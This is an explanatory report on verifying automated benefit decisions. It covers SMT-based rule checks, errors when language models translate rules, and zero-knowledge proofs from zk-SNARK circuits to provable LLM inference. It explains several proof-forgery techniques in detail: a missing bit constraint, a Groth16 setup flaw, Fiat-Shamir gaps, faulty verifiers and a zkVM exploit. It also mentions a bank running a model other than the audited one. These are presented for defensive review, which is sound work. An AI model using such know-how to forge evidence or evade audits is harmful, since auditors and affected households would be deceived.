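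The full test used 50 cases, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The researchers ran each case once as decided and once with the decision reversed, for a total of 100 runs. For student status, 90% of the verdicts were correct, and all were correct in the other four categories.

Naming the right provision was harder. The study scores this with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the core leaves out the expected provision or includes others. F1 ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla report that the cores consistently included the expected provision. If so, a score of 0.51 means that roughly two of every three provisions named in the income cases were not the expected one.

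These results support a narrower claim than the study's abstract, which states that the method "reveals violations of statutory requirements" in explanations that look reasonable to human readers. All the violations in the test came from reversing a decision, so the solver only had to detect that a reason for refusal cannot support an approval. The study did not test the method on notices with a real legal error, such as the wrong limit or an overlooked exception.

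The rules printed in the paper suggest that such errors could get through:

- The income rule makes every household above the limit ineligible. The San Diego appeal decision quotes exceptions for households with an elderly or disabled member and for those that qualify through another programme. With the rule as printed, the solver would reject a lawful approval.
- The student rule requires every student to have an exemption but does not mention eligibility. If a student has none, the facts contradict the rule whether the county approves or refuses.
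- None of the printed rules states when a household must receive the benefit. With these rules alone, a county could refuse someone whose income is below the limit without contradicting any of them. For applicants this is the most damaging kind of error.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge other limits. Their rules do not cover discretion or every exception, and errors in extracting the facts carry through to the verdict. They chose cases that depended on a single provision, and no agency has used the system. Several cores may explain the same conflict. A verdict of "unsatisfiable" means only that the explanation fails to justify the decision, so the applicant may still be ineligible.

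A working version could still help a county check its letters before sending them and help an applicant learn which provision to dispute.

### Errors in translating the rules

Encoding law by hand is slow. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) cites anecdotal reports that an experienced coder encodes four to five pages a day. Coders also disagree about what a text means. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes a study in which legally trained coders translated the Australian Copyright Act differently unless they had first agreed on its key terms. It also reports that an encoding of family benefits in Catala, a programming language for law, exposed a rule missing from OpenFisca, another rules program. A second, independent encoding is therefore a good way to find omissions, though it doubles the work.

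Language models translate rules much faster, but their mistakes can be hard to see. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes rules that a model translated in January 2024. When the model used a function that did not exist, the code failed to run, so the error was obvious. Other translations ran and looked plausible but were wrong, including a check that always returned true. The researchers accepted that check as correct and found the mistake only while preparing the paper. Newer models translate better, according to the paper, but a plausible translation still needs testing. For the household's rule, the agency should at least test incomes of 1,999, 2,000 and 2,001.

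In tests with newer agent policies, *NOMOS* (2026) also found that rules extracted by a language model were unsafe to enforce mechanically. Comparing each rule with the available tools and terms was enough to detect every type of structural defect in two sets of rules, but one further defect showed up only in recordings of the agent at work.

Formal methods can check part of the translation. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a specification from the policy, then the checking code, and then a proof that the code matches the specification. The proof does not show that the specification matches the policy, so if the model leaves an exception out of the specification, code that also leaves it out will still pass. *MANTRA* (2026) has a model generate both a set of checks and a description of how the tools behave, and uses Z3 to search for contradictions between them. This finds errors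 that appear in only one of the two, but not a misreading of the policy that the model repeats in both.

Accuracy figures need the same caution. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests language models on rules with nested exceptions, of the form "unless A, unless B". Leading models answered all 43 questions on a UK immigration requirement correctly but made errors when exceptions were nested more deeply. The paper reports that its own system, the Aethis Eligibility Module, agreed with the benchmark on all 225 scenarios and took less than a millisecond for each. This is the developers' claim about their own benchmark, and it measures agreement with the benchmark's formal rules, not whether those rules capture the statute.

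### Judgement, missing facts and conflicting rules

Even a faithful translation of the rules can leave a difficult judgement to be made outside the solver. CalFresh counts only income that the recipient "reasonably anticipates". The man in San Diego testified that his unemployment benefit might soon end, and without it his income would have been far below the limit. Someone had to judge whether the benefit was certain enough to count, but the solver received only the total. *Sapien* passes conditions written in ordinary language to a language model, which keeps the system running but replaces a provable check with another model's output. An agency does better to have a named official make the judgement and log it as a separate input that the household can dispute.

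A missing fact can lead a solver to approve a decision it should flag. Suppose the log does not include the reference numbers of the two pay records. If the software leaves those numbers open, the solver can choose values that differ and report no violation. To avoid this, the agency has to test both the case where the numbers match and the case where they differ. If the records could be either duplicates or separate payments, the right verdict is "undecidable", and a person should look at the payslips. *PolicyGuard* argues formally that if the same action is right after one conversation and wrong after another, a checker given only the action, without the conversation, must sometimes return the wrong verdict.

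Software also needs a default for undecided cases. *Prezta* (Wei, Ameer and colleagues, 2026), a system that controls access to industrial equipment, treats an undetermined result as a refusal. That is sensible when the danger is an intruder at a power station. But refusal would harm a household that depends on its benefit, so the agency should keep paying until someone resolves the question.

Rules can also contradict each other. Suppose a second rule guarantees the benefit to every household with a newborn child. If such a household has an income of 2,600, the solver would reject both stopping the benefit and continuing it. The core would show which two rules conflict, but which one should prevail is a legal question, so the agency must give the program a rule of priority to apply. XACML, the policy language that Wei and colleagues use, requires policy writers to choose one, such as "deny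 overrides", under which a single refusal outweighs any number of permissions.

### Proving a rule check in zero knowledge

An auditor who may not see the pay records cannot rerun the check, but the agency can prove its result in zero knowledge.

*ZKSMT*, by Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, does this for refutations like the one in the table above. The prover commits to a list of all expressions in the proof and a list of its steps. The protocol then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a valid rule and that the prover has skipped none. The verifier learns that the statements contradict each other without seeing them or the proof, but does learn the number of steps and how often each rule occurs.

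The measurements come from formulas used to verify software, not from law. Most took a few seconds, and the largest in the main test set took 39 seconds. A proof with 200,000 steps took about three hours, and larger ones ran out of memory. The specialised protocol handled a six-step proof in 2 seconds, while a general-purpose tool took 1 hour and 51 minutes. The household's refutation would also be short, so computation would not be the main obstacle. But unlike a zk-SNARK, this protocol needs the prover and verifier to exchange messages, and the agency would have to repeat it for each new auditor.

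If the formula is hidden, a proof about it is useless unless the verifier knows where the formula's statements came from, because anyone can write two statements that contradict each other. The agency would also have to prove that the formula contains the published income rule and the pay records it committed to in its log.

*Prezta* uses a succinct proof to check access rules before execution. A technician who wants to operate a device runs the access policy on their own computer, inside a program that produces a proof of the result. The device checks the proof and carries out the request only if the policy allowed it. Wei and colleagues use the proof because it is sound and quick to check, and they do not rely on its ability to hide data.

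Their software handled 323 of the 389 usable cases in a standard XACML test set and returned the expected result for all 323. Producing a proof took about 14 or 28 seconds, depending on the policy, on a server with 16 virtual processors. Checking a proof took about 15 milliseconds, and each proof was about 250 kilobytes. In most cases, the rules accounted for little of the proving time. An empty program took 3.8 seconds to prove, and removing the signature check on the technician's identity token cut the time to about 7 seconds for 89% of the policies. A benefits agency that pays monthly could easily wait 28 seconds before stopping a payment.

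The proof covers the compiled policy, so everyone has to trust the authority that translated the written rules into code. Wei and colleagues recommend giving each signed policy an expiry date so that nobody can use an outdated version. They warn that a user can produce a valid proof from forged inputs, so the device checks details such as the time and network address against its own sources. These checks would not expose the household's duplicate, so the agency would have to include the rule against duplicates in the policy before compiling it.

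## Proving a decision with a zk-SNARK

With a zk-SNARK, the agency produces a single proof that anyone can check without the agency's help, including a lawyer who takes on the household's case a year later. To produce the proof, the agency has to translate its rule into equations, and most of the known security flaws in such systems come from mistakes in that translation.

### Four properties

Zero-knowledge proofs go back to *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, first presented in 1985. In their setting, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true by answering the verifier's questions. Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of security flaws in zk-SNARKs, define three properties that the proof must have:

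- Completeness: an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement.
- Soundness: a dishonest prover cannot convince the verifier of a false statement, except with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing about the prover's private data except that suitable data exist.

The fourth property, succinctness, came later. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) call a proof succinct if its size and checking time grow roughly with the logarithm of the computation's size, or a power of that logarithm. Making the computation a thousand times larger then adds little to either. The smallest zk-SNARK proofs are 192 bytes, according to SIGARCH's *Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, an overview by three hardware researchers.

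SNARK stands for "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". It is an "argument" because soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. "Of knowledge" means that the prover must have the private data. The agency must therefore prove that it knows pay records matching its commitment, not merely that such records exist. Proving existence would be worthless because the commitment is a hash, and some other set of records, with some other random value, almost certainly has the same hash, although nobody can find it.

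### From the rule to the equations

The agency first commits to its data by publishing *c* = H(*r*, *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃), where the *p*s are the three pay amounts and *r* is a random value. The rule is public in this case, so it needs no commitment. If the agency used a secret model, it would also publish a hash of the model.

The next step is to translate the rule into a circuit, a set of equations that use only addition and multiplication. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 for some prime *p*, where counting returns to 0 after *p* − 1. If *p* is 10,007, then 10,000 + 10 = 3, and −1 equals 10,006. Real systems use much larger primes, often about 256 bits long.

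Numbers that wrap around have no natural order, so the circuit can't directly check that 2,600 is more than 2,000. DeStefano, Golub and colleagues describe the usual solution in *Spain*, a system for proving numerical computations. "More than 2,000" means at least 2,001, so the income minus 2,001 must be zero or a positive number of reasonable size. The prover shows this by writing the difference in binary.

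For the household, the difference is 2,600 − 2,000 − 1 = 599, or 001001010111 in 12 bits. The whole circuit looks like this:

| Equation | Purpose | Household's values |
|---|---|---|
| *c* = H(*r*, *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃) | Ties the amounts to the commitment | 1,000, 600 and 1,000 |
| *t* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ | Adds them up | 2,600 |
| *b*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ − 1) = 0, for each of 12 bits | Forces each bit to be 0 or 1 | 001001010111 |
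| *b*₀ + 2*b*₁ + 4*b*₂ + … + 2,048*b*₁₁ = *t* − 2,000 − 1 | Ties the bits to the difference | 1 + 2 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 512 = 599 |

The equation *b*(*b* − 1) = 0 forces *b* to be 0 or 1, because a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. The comparison needs 12 new variables and 13 equations, whereas an ordinary program needs a single instruction. The hash in the first row needs far more equations.

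The agency's software then computes the witness, the private values that satisfy all the equations: the three amounts, the random value, the total and the 12 bits.

### From the equations to a short proof

Sending the witness would convince the verifier but reveal the incomes. The prover instead encodes the values as polynomials, expressions such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1. Proof systems differ, but a simplified version for the 13 equations of the comparison shows how this works.

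For each of the 13 equations, the left side minus the right side is zero if the equation holds. Let *E* be a polynomial whose values at *x* = 1, 2, …, 13 are these differences. If every equation holds, *E* is zero at all 13 points, so it is divisible by *Z*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)…(*x* − 13), and the prover can find a polynomial *Q* with *E* = *Z* · *Q*. If any equation fails, no such *Q* exists.

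The prover commits to *Q* and to the polynomials that hold the witness, from which *E* follows. The verifier picks a random number *s*, and the prover reveals the values of the polynomials at *s*, with evidence that they match the commitments. The verifier checks that *E*(*s*) = *Z*(*s*) · *Q*(*s*). Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. With a degree of about a million (2²⁰) and a field of about 2²⁵⁴ numbers, a false claim has about a 1 in 2²³⁴ chance of passing the check. The prover also mixes random terms into the polynomials so that their values at *s* reveal nothing about the incomes.

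In software, this takes three functions. Setup turns the circuit into a proving key and a verification key. Prove takes the proving key, the public values and the witness, and returns the proof. Verify takes the verification key, the public values and the proof, and returns 1 or 0.

According to SIGARCH's overview, producing a zk-SNARK takes 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as long as the original computation. A rule check that takes a microsecond would therefore take at most about a second to prove, which is practical for the agency. Proofs for large language models need their own techniques.

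### What the verifier learns

If the household's proof passes, the verifier knows that whoever made it knew three amounts and a random value that match *c*, and that the amounts add up to between 2,001 and 6,096. The upper limit is 6,096 because 12 bits can express differences only up to 4,095. As a result, the agency could not prove that a household with an income of 7,000 is ineligible, which is a failure of completeness. With 32 bits, the circuit would cover any realistic income and reveal less about it.

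The rest of the public statement can also reveal information. A circuit with three places for pay records reveals that the household had at most three. In proofs about machine-learning models, the circuit usually reveals the model's general architecture, even if the weights (the numbers set in training) stay secret.

The verifier does not learn whether the amounts are true, so the duplicate goes unnoticed. The proof also does not show that the agency's payment system acted on the result. DeStefano and colleagues distinguish execution integrity, the assurance that an output came from running a given program, from program verification, which checks whether the program meets its specification. A zk-SNARK provides only the first, so somebody still has to compare the circuit with the benefit rules.

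### A forgery with one missing line

Suppose the programmer forgets the third row of the table, which forces each bit to be 0 or 1, and a dishonest official wants to prove that a household with an income of 1,600 is over the limit.

The difference is 1,600 − 2,000 − 1 = −401. In the small field with *p* = 10,007, −401 equals 9,606, which is too large to write with 12 bits. But the faulty circuit does not require each bit to be 0 or 1, so the official sets *b*₀ to 9,606 and the other eleven to 0. The sum is 9,606, the last equation holds, and the software produces a valid proof of a false statement. The third row would prevent this by requiring *b*₀(*b*₀ − 1) to be zero. Here the product is (−401) × (−402) = 161,202, which equals 1,090 in this field.

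Ordinary testing would miss the flaw. The agency's own software always computes genuine bits, so every test with an honest prover gives the right result, producing a proof for 2,600 and failing for 1,600. The forgery works only if someone changes the proving software, so a reviewer has to do that deliberately to test for it.

Too many bits can cause the same problem. In this small field, 14 bits can express any number up to 16,383, including 9,606, so the official could write −401 as 9,606 using only zeros and ones and satisfy every equation. The number of bits must therefore stay well below the bit length of the field's prime. This is easy with a 256-bit prime but needs attention when programmers choose smaller fields for speed.

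Chaliasos and colleagues found that flaws of this kind are the most common in practice. They collected 141 vulnerabilities reported between 2018 and 2024 in audit reports, public disclosures and the bug trackers of popular projects, and sorted them by the part of the system they affected. For each part, the last column gives an example involving the household.

| Part | Vulnerabilities | Example |
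|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 99 | A missing equation lets 1,600 pass as more than 2,000 |
| Proof system | 23 | The verification program skips a check |
| Surrounding application | 13 | The agency's website accepts last month's proof for this month |
| Compiler | 6 | A correct rule turns into the wrong equations |

Of the 99 circuit flaws, 95 were missing constraints. The most common causes were program logic wrongly translated into equations (34 cases), unrestricted inputs (25), and values that the software computes but no equation checks (14), as in the forgery above. Across all parts, 124 of the 141 flaws broke soundness, 14 broke completeness and only 3 broke zero knowledge. For a benefits agency, a false proof is thus a more realistic danger than a proof that leaks someone's income.

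These are counts of reported flaws, mostly from audits, so they do not show how often deployed systems are faulty. Many of the reports did not include a working attack, and the survey may miss kinds of flaws that auditors rarely look for. The recommended remedies are adding the missing range checks, documenting the input requirements of each part of a circuit, and using programming languages with proper data types. Specialised tools can find some of the missing constraints automatically.

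### The secrets behind the setup

Many zk-SNARKs, including those with the shortest proofs, rely on a trusted setup. Someone must first generate the two keys from secret random numbers and then destroy those numbers. Anyone who keeps them can forge proofs. If the benefits agency ran the setup alone, it could later forge a proof for any decision it liked, and no verifier would notice.

The usual protection is a public ceremony in which several organisations each contribute randomness. Nobody can reconstruct the secrets as long as at least one participant destroys its share. The agency's ceremony could include a court, an audit office and a welfare association.

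Proof systems differ in how often they need a ceremony. Groth16, the system with the shortest proofs, needs a new ceremony for every circuit. If the programmer writes the limit of 2,000 into the equations, raising it to 2,100 requires another ceremony, so the limit should be a public input instead. Plonk, another common system, can use one ceremony for many circuits. Transparent systems, such as zk-STARKs, need no ceremony because their setup uses no secrets, but their proofs can be several megabytes long and take longer to check.

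Transparent systems built on hashes are also more resistant to quantum computers, which could forge proofs in Groth16 and common versions of Plonk. An agency that uses Groth16 or one of those versions of Plonk can still protect its old evidence by putting each proof in its log and publishing the log's latest hash. If an outside record shows that a proof existed in 2026, it cannot have been forged with a quantum computer in 2040.

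Two thefts in February 2026 showed what a botched setup can cost. Veil Cash and FoomCash were services on public blockchains that let people withdraw cryptocurrency by proving that they had deposited some, without revealing which deposit was theirs. Both used Groth16, whose final check, in simplified form, is

*A* · *B* = *α* · *β* + *P* · *γ* + *C* · *δ*

Here *A*, *B* and *C* make up the proof, *P* is computed from the public statement, and the Greek letters are values from the setup. The real check uses points on an elliptic curve, which hide the numbers but let anyone test the equation. The scheme depends on *γ* and *δ* being different. In both services they were the same, so an attacker could copy *α* and *β* from the public verification key, use them as *A* and *B*, and choose *C* = −*P*. The last two terms then cancel, and the equation holds for any statement.

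According to Rekt News' *Default Settings*, the attacker at Veil Cash emptied the pool by making 29 withdrawals of 0.1 ether in a single transaction. FoomCash lost more, though estimates differ. Rekt News' *Blockchain Security Brief* (2026) puts the loss at $2.26 million, while the security firm QuillAudits reports about $1.3 million on one network and $316,000 on another. zkSecurity, a firm that audits such systems, traces real-world thefts of this kind to the setup phase, not the mathematics of Groth16. When Chaliasos and colleagues completed their survey two years earlier, they knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack on a SNARK system.

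### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

In the simplified protocol above, the verifier picked the random number *s* after the prover had committed to the polynomials. This order is essential because if the agency knew beforehand that *s* would be 5, it could choose a *Q* that gives the right value at 5 even though *E* is not divisible by *Z*.

A zk-SNARK uses the Fiat-Shamir method so that the prover can complete the proof without questions from the verifier. The prover computes the challenge *s* as the hash of the public statement and all its commitments so far, and the verifier later recomputes the hash. If the prover changes a commitment to suit a particular *s*, the hash changes, and so does *s*.

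This protection fails if the software leaves something out of the hash. If the agency's software hashes the prover's commitments but omits the public value *c*, the commitment to the pay records, the agency can choose all other parts of a false proof, compute *s*, and then solve the final equation for a *c* that makes the proof pass. This *c* looks random, as any commitment does, but the agency could never open it. If the agency had to enter *c* in its log before the decision, it could no longer choose *c* afterwards.

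Such mistakes have occurred in real software. Chaliasos and colleagues describe a group of them known as "Frozen Heart". They attribute these mistakes to papers that described their proof systems incompletely, so programmers who followed the published instructions got the hash wrong.

In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed in *How to Prove False Statements* that even a complete hash is not always enough. They attacked a well-known type of proof that checks a computation layer by layer. For any hash function the designer chooses, they could construct a circuit and a proof of a false statement about it that the verifier would accept. The circuit computes the same hash function that generates the verifier's questions, which lets a dishonest prover anticipate them. They also showed how to take any circuit and build a second one that gives the same output for every input, but for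 which they could "prove" a wrong output.

Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the result exciting in theory but does not expect it to break real systems, because the circuits it needs are highly contrived. That seems right for a benefits rule that outsiders write or review. His argument is less reassuring if the agency writes the circuit and shows outsiders only test results, because the manipulated circuit would pass every test.

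### Faults in the verification software

Even with a sound circuit and a proper setup, a false proof can pass if the program that checks it is faulty. *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK* (2026), by the security firm OtterSec, describes such a fault in the software of Dusk Network, a blockchain with a market value of about $60 million. In Plonk, numbers called selectors determine which equation applies at each point of the circuit. The verification key contains commitments to the selectors so that the prover cannot change the equations. Dusk's proofs included four values calculated from the selectors, and the verification program used them without checking them against the commitments. A dishonest prover could therefore make up these values and prove arbitrary false statements. OtterSec concluded that an attacker could have created unlimited amounts of the network's currency.

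A fault in a verification program affects everyone who checks proofs with it. A court that runs only the agency's program would accept the same forged proofs as the agency. A second program, written independently from the specification, would probably have rejected a forged Dusk proof.

### A valid proof of a false claim about quantum computing

With a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), programmers don't have to write equations by hand. The zkVM runs an ordinary program, and its circuit describes how a processor fetches and carries out each instruction in turn. The agency could write its benefit rule in a common programming language that reviewers could read. But a mistake in the program can still make the proof worthless, as a case from April 2026 shows.

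Google's Quantum AI group found an efficient way for a quantum computer to perform an important step in breaking elliptic curve cryptography, which protects much internet traffic and cryptocurrency. The group wanted to convince others of the result without publishing the method, so it wrote a program that tests a secret list of quantum operations on 9,024 random inputs and counts the resources those operations need. Google ran this program in a zkVM and published proofs of the counts for two versions of its method.

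Two weeks later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* presented a proof of a seemingly better result. Google's verification software accepted it using the same verification key as for the original proofs.

| Resource | Google, fewest gates | Google, fewest qubits | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |
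| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates (a costly kind of operation) | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 |

The claim was false. The security firm's method used almost six million Toffoli gates and could not have run on a quantum computer at all. It exploited two mistakes in Google's program:

- The program did not check whether the secret input was well formed, presumably because each extra check makes the proof more expensive. An operation with an invalid code number made the program skip the counter but still carry out the operation.
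- The program allowed an operation to use the same qubit as both input and output. This made it possible to reset a qubit to zero, which breaks the rule that these quantum operations must be reversible.

The cryptography worked as designed. Google's program really had run on the firm's input and returned those numbers. Google has since patched the program. Its scientific claims are unaffected, because the flaws did not show that its own counts were wrong. Trail of Bits could find the mistakes only because Google had published the program and good instructions for it.

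An agency's program could fail in the same way. Suppose it adds up all pay records and separately compares records of type "salary" to find duplicates. An official who could enter a record with an invalid type might get its amount included in the total without the record being checked for duplicates. The program therefore has to treat every private input as untrusted, even if the agency supplied it, because the proof is for people who don't trust the agency.

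### Proofs of benchmark results

An early use of zk-SNARKs in machine learning was to prove how well a secret model performs. A company that sells such a model can publish any test score, and buyers cannot check it without the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the company run the model on a public test set and publish a proof for each answer, along with a hash of the weights. When a customer later uses the model, the company can prove that the answer came from weights with the same hash, and so from the model that achieved the score.

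The company does not have to make the second proof at once. South and colleagues suggest "predict, then prove", in which the customer gets the answer immediately and the proof later or only on request. If a benefits agency did this, a household might lose its benefit before anyone asked for a proof. An agency that can produce a proof within seconds should do so before it sends the order to stop payment.

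Proving time rose steeply with model size. A linear regression took 0.1 seconds to prove. A small language model with 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes for each piece of text it generated, typically a word or part of one, and needed a proving key of 219 gigabytes. Checking was fast throughout, and even the language model's proof took only 2.7 seconds to check and occupied 0.7 megabytes.

South and colleagues also point out that a proven test score is only as useful as the test. A company could truthfully prove a high overall accuracy for a face recognition model that performs much worse for some groups. Outsiders can calculate the accuracy for each group if the company publishes each proven answer, but not if it proves only the overall accuracy.

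### Auditing a model on request

Scaramuzza and colleagues built ZKMLOps, a framework that organises such proofs for regulatory audits. In their example, a bank has to show an auditor that a credit score came from the approved model and approved input data. The bank commits to the model with a hash of the compiled circuit, the weights and any other files the calculation needs. It commits to the approved inputs with the root of a Merkle tree, the structure that also lets an agency prove that an entry is in its log. The proof then shows that the committed model produced the score from an input in the tree.

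A benefits agency could use the same technique to connect its proofs to its log. It would prove that the three pay records are entries in the log with a given root, instead of publishing a separate commitment for each case.

The researchers measured the framework on a desktop computer with 48 gigabytes of memory, using two proof programs, ezkl and snarkjs:

| Model | Parameters | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
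|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ezkl | 110 | 0.61 s | 0.16 s | 33 KB |
| Logistic regression, snarkjs | 110 | 0.41 s | 0.33 s | 21 KB |
| Small neural network for credit risk, ezkl | 7,800 | 0.74 s | 0.15 s | 21 KB |
| Five image classifiers (MobileNet-v2), ezkl | 415,000 to 3.5 million | 7.7 to 7.9 s | Not reported | Not reported |

Running the logistic regression without a proof takes 4.7 microseconds, so the proof takes about 100,000 times as long. Even so, if a proof about the agency's rule took 0.61 seconds, the agency would need less than two hours a month to prove 10,000 decisions to stop benefits.

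The proving times for the image classifiers should be treated with caution. The largest classifier does about 30 times as much arithmetic as the smallest, yet all five took nearly the same time to prove. Scaramuzza and colleagues explain that ezkl padded all five circuits to the same size. This explains the similar times, but not how the largest classifier's arithmetic fits into a circuit of that size. In tests by South and colleagues, a model with less than a hundredth of that arithmetic took 142 seconds to prove. Scaramuzza and colleagues also ran each classifier only once, because they wanted to test the framework rather than measure proving time precisely. Anyone planning to audit a model as large as their largest classifier should repeat the measurement first.

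Scaramuzza and colleagues consider full zero-knowledge auditing worthwhile when an auditor asks about individual decisions, has to keep the model and data confidential, and wants evidence that can still be verified months later without trusting a hardware manufacturer. For a constant stream of decisions, they recommend proving only a sample. They prefer special hardware if the parties are willing to trust it. The household's case fits the first description, since the dispute concerns one decision and may reach a court long afterward.

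They also name two gaps the proof leaves open. The proof covers the committed model, which may not be the one in daily use, so a bank could have one model approved and run another, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests. To close this gap, the bank needs signed statements from its hardware about the software it is running, or a log that links every input and output to the committed model.

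The second gap comes from rounding. A circuit works with whole numbers, so the software has to round the model's weights, which can change results by up to 0.1%. If the agency used a model to estimate incomes, an estimate of 2,001 could become 1,999 and fall on the other side of the limit. An agency that only adds up recorded amounts avoids this problem because those amounts are already whole numbers. DeStefano and colleagues instead prove that each equation holds within an agreed margin of error, but their system is not designed to hide the inputs.

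### What to ask when someone presents a proof

A court clerk or welfare adviser who receives a proof from the agency should get answers to four questions, with an expert's help if needed, but does not have to understand polynomials.

1. Which statement does it prove? The agency should write it out with all public values, for instance: "The three amounts in commitment *c* add up to more than 2,000." If the decision letter claims that the agency calculated the household's income correctly, the proof does not support the letter.
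2. Which commitment does it refer to? The value should match one that the agency published before the dispute, such as an entry in its log. The agency should also be able to open it for the household, which has every right to see its own pay records.
3. Which verifier accepted it? The answer should include the version of the software, the verification key and, where the system needs one, the record of the setup ceremony. After a security patch, someone should check old proofs again with the new version.
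4. Who reviewed the circuit? A useful review comes from someone independent of the agency who tried to prove false statements, such as an income of 1,600 being over the limit. The reviewer should also compile the published source code and confirm that the result matches the circuit behind the verification key.

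## Proving what a large model did, and cheaper substitutes

The household's income check needs only a few equations and a hash. If the agency also uses a large language model to read the payslips, a proof has to cover far more arithmetic. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick uses about 17 billion numbers to process each token (a word or part of a word). A request of 1,024 tokens, about a page and a half of text, therefore takes more than 17 trillion multiplications. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) still described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large models. That November, the AI company Anthropic published a system that can prove a single run, or inference, of Llama 4 Maverick. These proofs take a lot of computation, and for many purposes evidence that takes less is enough.

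### Why neural networks are costly to prove

Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Each entry in the result is the sum of many products, so multiplying two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices takes more than a billion multiplications. A circuit with one equation per multiplication would need more than a billion equations for a single step of the model.

Between these products, the model applies functions that are hard to build from a circuit's additions and multiplications. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the prover has to prove the sign of every input. The prover can write the number in binary, as in the comparison with the income limit, or use a lookup table, showing that the input and output appear together in a public list of permitted pairs. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes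 lookup tables as a typical solution.

Models also normally compute with floating-point numbers, which store digits and a scale, much like 3.7 × 10⁻¹. A circuit works only with whole numbers, so the software multiplies each number by a fixed factor and rounds. With a factor of 1,000, the weight 0.3712 becomes 371 and the input 2.5 becomes 2,500. Their product, 927,500, contains the factor twice, so the software divides by 1,000 and keeps 927. The prover has to show that 927,500 equals 927 × 1,000 plus a remainder of 500, and that the remainder is between 0 and 999. Without the check on the remainder's range, the prover could claim any result. The 927 represents 0.927, slightly less than the exact product, 0.928.

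### Checking a long sum with sum-check

The sum-check protocol lets a verifier check a long sum of products without recalculating it. Suppose one step of the model multiplies the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 by the inputs 2, 1, 3 and 5 and adds the results. The prover has committed to both lists and claims the total is 33.

1. The prover splits each list in half and draws a straight line through each pair of matching numbers. The weights 1 and 3 give 1 + 2*z*, which is 1 at *z* = 0 and 3 at *z* = 1. The weights 2 and 4 give 2 + 2*z*, and the inputs give 2 + *z* and 1 + 4*z*.
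2. It multiplies each weight line by the matching input line, adds the products and sends the result, 4 + 15*z* + 10*z*². At *z* = 0 this equals the total for the first halves, 4. At *z* = 1 it equals the total for the second halves, 29.
3. The verifier checks that 4 + 29 = 33 and picks a random number, say *z* = 3. The expression then equals 139.
4. At *z* = 3, the lines give the weights 7 and 8 and the inputs 5 and 13. The prover now has to show that these shorter lists have a total of 139.
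5. It repeats the procedure and sends 35 + 61*z* + 8*z*². The verifier checks that 35 + 104 = 139 and picks *z* = 2, which gives 189.
6. Each list has shrunk to one number, 9 for the weights and 21 for the inputs. The prover reveals both, with evidence that they follow from the committed lists, and the verifier checks that 9 × 21 = 189.

If the prover claimed a total of 34, it would have to send a different expression in step 2 to pass the check in step 3. Two different expressions of this kind are equal for at most two values of *z*, and the verifier picks *z* from an enormous range. The false claim therefore almost certainly leads to another, until the verifier detects the error in the last step.

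Each round halves the lists, so a sum of a million products takes 20 rounds. For a matrix product, the verifier picks a random weighted sum of all the entries, which a single wrong entry would almost certainly change. Sum-check then reduces this sum to one value from each matrix. For the two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, this takes ten rounds, and the prover sends 30 numbers in total. The prover still has to multiply the matrices, but the protocol adds only a few million steps instead of a billion equations.

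To prove a whole model's computation, many systems use the GKR protocol, which works backwards from the model's output. Sum-check turns a claim about one layer's results into a claim about the previous layer's, until only claims about the input and the committed weights remain. As in other zk-SNARKs, a hash can replace the verifier's random choices.

The prover also has to commit to its data and prove the non-linear functions, so proving is still slow. Sanjaya and colleagues measured zkGPT, a system of this type, on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. On a machine with 192 processor cores, zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens. The same machine computed the response in 94.55 milliseconds, so the proof took about 1,560 times as long. Using more than 16 processor threads did not make zkGPT any faster, because the threads had to wait for data from memory. The researchers' own system, zkComposer,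 divides the model into parts and proves them in parallel. Neighbouring parts share a commitment to the values that pass between them, so the prover cannot change those values from one part to the next. On GPT-2, zkComposer reduced proving time by a factor of up to 6.84.

### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) addresses the problem that people who use a model over the internet cannot check which model answered. A routing service may have substituted a cheaper one, or an attacker may have altered the reply. Anthropic built a prototype, FlashProve, with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It lets the provider commit to a model's weights and later prove that this model produced a particular reply.

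Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) gives the main measurements:

- The provider needs about 39 minutes to compute a commitment, which covers roughly 16 million requests. Each client downloads 6.5 megabytes once.
- With one H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) made by Nvidia, the prover handles about 110 tokens a second.
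- The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up 18.78 megabytes.
- Checking it takes 17 seconds with 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds with one, and needs no GPU.
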